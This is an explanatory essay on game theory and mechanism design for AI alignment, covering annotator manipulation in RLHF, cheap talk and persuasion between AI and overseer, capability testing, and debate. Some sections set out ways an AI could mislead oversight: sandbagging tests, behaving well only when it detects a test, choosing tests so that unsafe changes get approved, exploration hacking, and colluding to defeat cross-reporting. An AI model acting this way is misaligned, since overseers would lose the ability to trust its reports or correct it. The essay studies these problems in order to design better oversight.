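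Researchers can measure how far a policy is from equilibrium with the duality gap, which depends on how well the best possible competing policy would do against it. The gap is zero only at equilibrium. But nobody can search through every competing policy, and if the preference model judges the comparisons, its mistakes will affect the result. A more direct check is to ask a new sample of people to compare the trained model's answers with alternatives, and to report the results separately for each group.

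## Can people or AI agents gain by misreporting what they want?

The rules in the last section combine what people report, but people who understand a rule may misreport what they want. Suppose Ann ranks four options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. On each ballot, an option gets one point for every option below it, which ranks the options in the same order as the Borda score. B wins by 8 points to 7. If Ann instead reports A, C, D, B, she takes two points from B, and A wins by 7 to 6, even though two of the three voters put B first.

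If the others do the same to A by reporting B, C, D, A, B and C tie on 6 points. C may then win on a coin toss, even though all three voters prefer both A and B to it.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that changing the rule cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose a rule picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, voters may submit any ranking, and at least three options can win. Then either the rule is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite, or it is not strategyproof, meaning that a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and it doesn't apply to votes between two options, where majority voting is strategyproof.

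Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. Any such rule that is strategyproof must be a lottery over procedures that either let one voter choose from a fixed menu or decide between two fixed outcomes. Choosing an annotator at random and using their favourite answer is strategyproof, but using maximal lotteries is not.

### The median and its limits

Restricting the preferences people can have makes it possible to design rules that give them no reason to misreport, but averaging their reports can still reward misreporting. Suppose three people want a chatbot's level of caution set to 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give 5, but the third person can raise it to about 5.7 by reporting 10. Without an upper limit, they could report 17 and get the 8 they want.

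The median is also 5, and it stays there if the third person reports 10 or 17. Reporting less than 5 would only move it further from 8. The first person is in the mirror-image position, and the second already has their ideal. So nobody gains by misreporting, provided each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. This condition excludes rankings such as 2 first, 8 second and 5 last, so the theorem doesn't apply. (The median gives no protection against someone who runs extra copies of an agent to get more votes.)

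A developer could choose several settings by taking the median request for each. People can't gain by misreporting if every combination is possible and their preferences about one setting don't depend on the others. Suppose the settings are technical detail and explanation, and three people want (2, 2), (6, 2) and (8, 8). The medians are 6 for detail and 2 for explanation. If the third person finds unexplained detail useless, they may prefer (2, 2) to (6, 2), and can get it by claiming to want a detail level of 2.

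Combining the medians may also give an impossible result. If three people each want a summary devoted entirely to a different topic, the median share of every topic is zero, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The developer then has to adjust the result, which can give people a new reason to misreport.

### Several people teaching one AI

In an assistance game, an AI system tries to help a person whose goals it must learn from their behaviour. With one person, both sides want the AI to learn correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that serves several people and maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person then has a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

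In the main example, people demonstrate a task and the AI learns to match the average features of the demonstrations. A person who wants to control the result should demonstrate the number of people times their own ideal, minus the sum of everyone else's demonstrations. In the example above, this gives 3 × 8 − (2 + 5) = 17. If no possible demonstration matches that target exactly, the person can only get as close as the possible demonstrations allow.

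Fickinger and colleagues relate this to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters trained it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

They propose that the AI learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. Someone who does a job badly to mislead the AI also has to live with the result. Let β be the weight a person gives to the direct results of their demonstration compared with the results of what the AI does later. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M and each person makes a single choice, a misleading demonstration loses the person at least β and gains them at most M. Honesty is therefore best whenever β is above M, whatever method the AI uses to combine the demonstrations.

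This condition is demanding. If M is 10, people's own work has to matter to them more than ten times as much as the AI's later action, so the guarantee mainly covers cases where they have little interest in steering the AI. But smaller weights also help. Suppose three people are each voting for one of three options. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while voting for the second choice secures 0.4. If β is 1, the false vote also directly reduces the voter's payoff by 0.1, which is more than the gain. Across all possible payoffs that add up to 1, the share for which manipulation is worthwhile falls from one third to one ninth when β is 1.

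### Annotators who want to steer the model

In ordinary RLHF, an annotator's labels affect the annotator only by changing the model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the Borda count implicit in reward training gives annotators an incentive to misreport. They can use Ann's trick and rank a strong rival to their favorite response below responses they like less.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two methods designed for annotators with different preferences are also open to manipulation. Suppose one annotator values only detail and another only humour. Response P scores 0.5 on each, and response Q scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. P has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike humour as much as the second likes it, their reports on humour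 cancel out and Q wins. The first annotator then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can reduce total welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator can claim a strong preference just by answering very consistently.

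But making RLHF strategyproof can mean losing most of the welfare it could achieve. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and there is a compromise worth 0.99 to everybody. Choosing a random annotator's favourite is strategyproof, but it gives the annotators an average value of 0.01, while the compromise would give them 0.99. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies Gibbard's results, so the limit, like those results, concerns the worst case over all possible preferences.

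Their own method avoids this limit by adding assumptions. It fits a separate reward to each annotator's labels, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and takes the median weight for each feature. Since the labels give only estimates of the weights, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. The crucial assumption is that a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. If the weights were known exactly, the best policy would push each feature to its maximum when its median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. In effect, annotators vote on whether they want more or less of each feature, and exaggerating doesn't help in a vote between two options.

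With estimated weights, an annotator can still gain a little by lying, but at most by an amount proportional to

κ × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of labels from each annotator, and κ is larger when those labels cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling n halves the limit. With k annotators, the welfare loss is at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and a similar coverage factor. If the number of annotators doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep the second term from growing.

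The first term depends on the median weight approaching the average as annotators are added. That happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. If 60% of annotators give humour a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3, the average is 0.6 but the median is −1. The method would then remove as much humour as possible, however many annotators took part. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs, not experiments, and don't estimate how often real annotators lie. A paid annotator may not care how the model turns out, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers might.

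Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that people's values are weighted sums of features, but they set aside how to estimate the weights. They prove that if every question the model will face is a choice between two answers, holding a vote on each question is strategyproof. A single model can also match the average effect of following a randomly chosen person. Ordinary RLHF approaches this rule under certain conditions, including that annotators are perfectly consistent and that each supplies the same share of the labels on every question. Training the model harder towards high scores would change the rule.

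### Paying people to be honest

Payments offer another way around the theorem. The standard scheme, called VCG after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges each person for the loss their report causes to others. In the example with detail and humour, the first annotator's lie makes the second lose 0.5, so the first is charged 0.5. Lying then leaves the first annotator with 0.25, while honesty leaves them with 0.5 and no charge. The second annotator has to pay 0.25 even for an honest report, because that report changes the winner from Q to P and makes the first annotator lose 0.25.

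*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies groups that each submit a reward model to a developer who maximises total welfare. Without payments, a group that values every response positively but not equally can do better by misreporting, whatever the other groups do. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that suitable charges make honesty the best strategy for individual annotators and maximise welfare. It suggests that public agencies could impose these charges through taxes, or AI companies could impose them through annotators' pay.

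Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. The developer would have to put a monetary value on how much each annotator cares about the model's behaviour, and someone with a strong political motive might gladly pay. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) briefly describes other schemes, which reward annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. These can encourage careful work when there is no correct answer to check against, but simply paying for agreement would discourage honest minority views.

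Even honest labels can produce an unfair result. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that whoever decides which person judges which item can steer a model even if everyone tells the truth. In a simulation based on 104 people's judgments of chatbot responses, a developer used each person's past answers to predict who would call a response unsafe, and assigned judges accordingly. Every person still judged three responses, and every response got three judges with the same gender mix as before. In one split of the data, the trained model flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% under assignments that ignored past answers. In another split, the rate rose only from 0% to 5%. In a separate test on videos, fixing some of the assignments by a rule that ignored people's judgments reduced the steering.

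### Do language models misreport?

Agents that vote or apply for things on behalf of principals face the same incentives. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 600 small elections to test whether language models can gain by voting dishonestly. Each election has five voters and three to five options, and uses one of five voting rules. The model sees its assigned preferences and all the other ballots. A solver tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120, and checks whether any would have produced a winner the model prefers, under its assigned preferences, to the result of an honest vote. The model succeeds if its ballot produces such a winner, and gets separate credit for finding the best possible result. In half the elections no dishonest ballot helps, so the benchmark can also show whether models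 lie when they have nothing to gain.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published their design and baselines but no language model results, so it is still unknown how often models find a profitable misreport and which voting rule resists them best. In the baselines, random ballots succeed in 22% of cases where a profitable misreport exists, with rates from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting. Borda's lower rate doesn't mean it is safer, because a study the paper cites, by Holliday and colleagues, tested more than 100,000 small neural networks with limited information and found Borda comparatively easy to learn to manipulate and instant-runoff comparatively hard.

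*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested language models in a related setting. Five agents, who knew everyone's preferences, each submitted a ranking of five places, such as jobs or schools. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, the latter with reasoning switched off.

Agents reported honestly 99% to 100% of the time when they took turns in random order and each got its favourite remaining place. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that no agent can gain by lying. Agents were honest far less often under the Boston rule, which makes the places given out in each round permanent. An agent that ranks a popular place first and doesn't get it may then find its second choice already taken. Agents that lied under this rule often got a better place.

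Deferred acceptance avoids that problem by keeping every acceptance provisional until the end, and it is strategyproof for the applicants. On two sets of preferences, agents were honest 95% of the time under deferred acceptance and 87% under a more efficient variant that is not strategyproof. In an earlier experiment, people were honest about 55% and 70% of the time, respectively. The agents responded to the difference in incentives as theory predicts, but people did not. However, the agents' lies under the variant often backfired, and Gemini was typically honest only 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule that is harder to follow. The agents also named the rules and their best strategies in their reasoning without prompting, so some of their honesty may come from answers learned from textbooks.

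### Does difficulty protect a vote?

If every reasonable rule allows profitable lies, a designer could choose one under which they are hard to find. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a profitable lie is NP-hard under single transferable vote (called instant-runoff voting when there is one winner), so no known method is fast for every election. A voter who checked every possible ranking would have 120 to try with five options, 3.6 million with ten, and more than two billion billion with twenty.

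Computational hardness is weak protection against capable AI systems. Many votes have only a few options, and an agent that can write and run code can check all 120 ballots as easily as the benchmark's solver does. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so typical elections may be easy to manipulate, and an agent needs only a lie that works, not the best one. Some rules have no hard cases for a single voter. Under Borda, a voter who knows the other ballots can rank first the option they want to elect, then rank the rest from weakest to strongest. Fickinger and colleagues also found that a computer can quickly calculate the best misleading demonstration.

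Keeping ballots secret is probably more useful, because a voter who doesn't know how others will vote can't tell which lie will work. But an agent may predict other agents' votes well if they are all copies of the same model, and agents working for one principal can share what they know.

Making profitable lies hard to find also protects some people less than others. If only the most capable agents can find such lies, their principals gain at the expense of everyone whose agent reports honestly. A strategyproof rule removes this advantage, but the group may have to give up a compromise that nearly everyone would have liked, as in the example of the 100 annotators.

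## Can the rules of oversight give a strategic AI a reason to be honest?

The voters and annotators in the last section could misreport only what they wanted. An AI that reports on its own work may also know facts that its overseer can't check, and it may want a different result. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) suggests reading "wants" as shorthand for choices coherent enough to describe as maximising something, which need not imply feelings. An overseer who doesn't know what the AI wants can still choose the rules under which it reports and acts.

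### When talk is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of biased advice, known as cheap talk because messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and nobody can verify them. Suppose an AI knows what fraction of a computing budget a project needs, and that fraction is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to grant exactly that amount, while the AI wants that amount plus a bias, b. Each loses the square of the distance between the grant and its own ideal.

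If b is 0.05, exact reports can't last. An overseer who believed them would give the AI a reason to add 0.05. If the overseer then subtracted 0.05, the AI would add 0.10, and so on. Vaguer reports can last:

| AI's report | True need | Overseer's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

At the border between two reports, the AI must be indifferent between them, so its ideal grant has to lie halfway between the two actual grants. At the lower border of 0.133, for example, the AI's ideal grant is 0.183, halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. This condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 here. A fourth report is impossible because four such intervals would add up to more than 1.2, and the full range is only 1.

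*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that j different reports are possible only if the bias b is below 1/(2j(j − 1)). Two reports therefore require a bias below 0.25, and at 0.25 or more the overseer learns nothing. With three reports, the overseer's typical error is 0.13, compared with 0.29 without advice. But a small bias doesn't guarantee useful advice. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that there is always another equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores it.

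A less reliable channel can help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) prove in *Noisy talk* that a small chance of scrambling the message improves the outcome at almost every level of bias. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who imagined a sender releasing a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations. A released pigeon arrives half the time, so when none arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never released. This doubt makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would have been useless.

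Language models reveal much more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the true number, a bias and the payoff rule, and asked each to send one message. At a bias of 0.12, the best equilibrium has only two possible reports and conveys 18% of the available information. The models conveyed 82% on average, excluding one model that often broke the required format. They mostly stated the true number plus their bias, even when the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff. An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it from such a report to recover the true number, but one who takes the report at face value will be off by the full bias.

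Some of these models could play more strategically. When the prompt mentioned how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. Training that rewarded a model for influencing the overseer's decision could well lead it to use this ability.

### True reports that mislead

Banning false statements doesn't remove the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Everyone knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation gives these results:

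| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| **30 guilty defendants** | 30 | 0 |
| **70 innocent defendants** | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50%, which is just enough for this judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100, although a complete investigation would have led her to convict only 30. Nobody has lied or hidden anything. The judge is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation.

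An AI coding agent that chooses its own tests is in the prosecutor's position. If 30% of its changes are safe and the overseer approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be safe, the agent can get 60% of its changes approved by choosing tests that pass all the safe changes and three sevenths of the unsafe ones. Half the approved changes are then unsafe. So even if every statement in a report is true, the overseer still needs to know who chose the tests.

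A stricter standard helps, because if the overseer approves only changes that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the agent can get at most 33 out of 100 changes approved, and 30 of those are safe. But the overseer has to keep to that standard even when a change is 60% likely to be safe and would be worth approving on its own merits. If the agent expects the overseer to give in, it can go back to weaker tests. The overseer could also choose the tests instead of the agent.

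Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal a result once it exists. An AI that runs tests privately could leave out the failures, so the overseer needs a record of every run and should treat a missing result as a failure. These rules are still needed when the AI is better aligned, because Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce how much the sender reveals.

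The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes persuasion in its list of open problems for economists. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks whether an overseer that knows an AI is trying to deceive it could get more information by limiting the form of the AI's messages, and how far the persuasion results depend on assumptions such as perfect rationality.

### Paying for results

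An overseer could ignore what an AI says and reward what it achieves, but the AI may have ways of earning the reward that nobody has thought of. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies an employer who knows only some of the actions available to a worker and judges each contract by how it would perform in the worst case, whatever other actions the worker might have.

Suppose the employer pays the worker a third of output and knows one way of working that would leave the worker with 400 after costs. The worker will choose another way only if it leaves them at least as well off, so their pay is at least 400 on average. The employer keeps twice what she pays, so she gets at least 800 on average, even if she never finds out what the worker did. Carroll proves that no other contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays a fixed share of output. Kambhampati,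 Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, later showed that choosing at random among linear contracts can improve the guarantee by an arbitrarily large amount.

In Carroll's model, neither output nor the worker's pay can fall below zero. Sabotage can push output below zero, and then the worker's payoff no longer tracks the employer's. Suppose the worker finds a costless gamble that is equally likely to produce 2,700 or to cause 10,000 of damage. The worker gets either 900 or nothing, an average of 450, and so prefers the gamble to the known method. The employer gets either 1,800 or −10,000, an average of −4,100.

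Measuring output upwards from the worst possible disaster would restore the minimum of zero, but the employer would then owe the worker a third of all the damage the worker hadn't caused, or about 3,300 for doing nothing. An AI might also value the damage for its own sake. Carroll's model excludes this because every action either costs the worker something or is free. AISI wants researchers to find the best contract when an overseer has to accept a less useful AI in exchange for a lower chance of severe harm.

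### Testing as a game

Overseers also test AI systems before deciding how much freedom to give them. Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards for more capable models. If an AI prefers fewer restrictions, such a policy gives it a reason to fail the test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An AI can understate its ability on a test but not overstate it, because it can't pass a test that is too hard for it.

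In the model, the right action is a number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI knows this number but prefers an action higher by its bias, b. It also faces a cap on its action, such as a spending limit. If the overseer knows the bias, the best cap is 1 − b, or the AI's own upper limit if that is lower. A cap of 1 − b equals the average right action in the cases where the cap keeps the AI from taking the action it prefers.

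Suppose a weak AI can't go above 0.8 and has a bias of 0.2, while a strong AI can reach 1 and has a bias of 0.3. The overseer would like to cap the weak one at 0.8 and the strong one at 0.7, but the strong AI would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. If the two are equally likely, the overseer's best option is to cap both at about 0.75, and testing doesn't help. If the strong AI's bias were only 0.1, the overseer would want to cap it at 0.9. The strong AI would then have a reason to show its full ability, and the overseer would do as well as if it had known which AI it had.

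So the value of a capability test depends on whether more capable systems are better or worse aligned, which the test doesn't measure. The model also assumes that the overseer already knows how bias varies with capability. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models sandbagged, deliberately doing worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of their abilities.

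An AI that can recognise tests can also choose to behave well only when tested. Suppose an AI gains 1 by breaking a rule in real work and loses 9 by breaking it in a test, and 20% of its tasks are tests. If it can't tell them apart, its expected gain from breaking the rule is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it obeys. Now suppose it classifies each task correctly 90% of the time. A task that looks real has only about a 3% chance of being a test, so the expected gain from breaking the rule is about 0.73. The AI therefore passes 90% of its tests and breaks the rule in 90% of its real work. To deter it, the overseer would have to turn more than half of all tasks into tests or make the tests harder to recognise.

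According to Bergemann and colleagues, one study found that frontier models could tell test transcripts from real ones well above chance. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5 can do this when asked, although it rarely mentions the distinction in more realistic tests. So if a model doesn't say it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that it has been fooled. AISI points out that overseeing an AI also differs from ordinary economics because developers can retrain the AI in response to what it does. An AI that knows this may choose its answers to avoid being changed.

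### What the funded economists have produced

AISI funded the work by Bergemann and colleagues through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding at £27 million and describes the Bergemann project as a study of mechanism design, information design and what AI systems should remember or forget. The September 2026 paper is a preliminary draft with proofs and stylised examples but no experiments.

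If an AI has complete freedom, the overseer's expected loss is the square of the AI's average bias plus the variance of the overseer's uncertainty about that bias. With an average bias of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Halving the standard deviation would reduce the loss by 0.03, while removing the average bias would reduce it by only 0.01. When the overseer can restrict what the AI does, progress in alignment research makes progress in understanding the AI more valuable, and vice versa.

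In another result, a weak AI supervises a strong one. The weak AI can see how biased the strong one is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but it doesn't know the right action and may be biased itself. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schedules from which the weak AI chooses one for the strong AI. Whatever the two biases are, the weak AI prefers the schedule that leads the strong AI to choose the human's favourite action. This guarantee assumes that the weak AI reads the strong AI's bias correctly and that both systems respond to rewards exactly as modelled.

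They also show that an overseer could in theory bring about any outcome by scoring AI systems on their reports about one another, if rewards are unlimited and each system has distinct beliefs about the others. They present this result as a benchmark. Such schemes could fail if the systems collude, and AISI wants a precise definition of the independence the schemes require.

### Debate between two AIs

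Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. If a good opponent can always expose a false answer, the best strategy is to give a true one.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, the first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a library the program uses, which a person can look up. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, six rounds can narrow a million claims to one.

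This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into a hundred difficult claims, one of which is false, without knowing which one. The honest debater may be certain there is a flaw but have only a 1% chance of picking the right claim to attack. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unintentionally in early debate experiments.

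Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the opponent's role. A prover, Alice, breaks the question into claims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns each claim a probability. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't reliably show that any of these figures is wrong. But if the claims were independent, the chance that all hundred are true would be 37%, and her argument would fail.

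They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest Alice can always win if her argument is stable, roughly meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't change the conclusion. A correct argument with a hundred essential steps may be unstable because small doubts about each step add up, and the judge would then reject it. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers have since corrected.

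### How debate has worked in experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human and AI judges. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes false.

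| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people judge more accurately, but they were still wrong too often, given that guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but in most settings AI judges showed no improvement comparable to people's.

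A judge's weaknesses also matter, because debate rewards whatever persuades the judge. In 196 of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) for which judges explained their decisions, one debater used an argument designed to exploit a human bias. The judges sided with that debater 62% of the time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it, though five combinations are too few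 to establish a rule. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the benefit came almost entirely from having an independent critic rather than from the back-and-forth that the theory emphasises.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that weak judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when two models tried to resolve their disagreements than when the models debated. This is a good reason to prefer collaboration when the models are trying to help. It is weaker evidence for using collaboration with models that want to mislead the judge, which are the main reason for making debate adversarial.

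Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates, so they don't test whether the game makes an AI honest. Experiments that train the debaters come closer to testing this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used exchanges in which one AI offers a solution, another criticises it and the first replies. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite an experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

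### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The theorems about debate describe how the game ends if both AI systems play it well, but training might not produce systems that do. The alignment team at UK AISI is particularly concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training can never reinforce them. For example, a model that never tried its best arguments against a false answer would never learn to make them. As a check, the team suggests training one debater further while holding the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing as well as it could.

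Even a successfully trained AI would make some errors. If it were right 99.9% of the time, it would still give 1,000 wrong answers to a million questions. If these were scattered randomly, as in ordinary learning theory, most would probably do little damage, but a strategic AI could save them for the few questions where a wrong answer matters most. The alignment team suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer is decisive, which would be easier for routine research advice than for a one-time decision.
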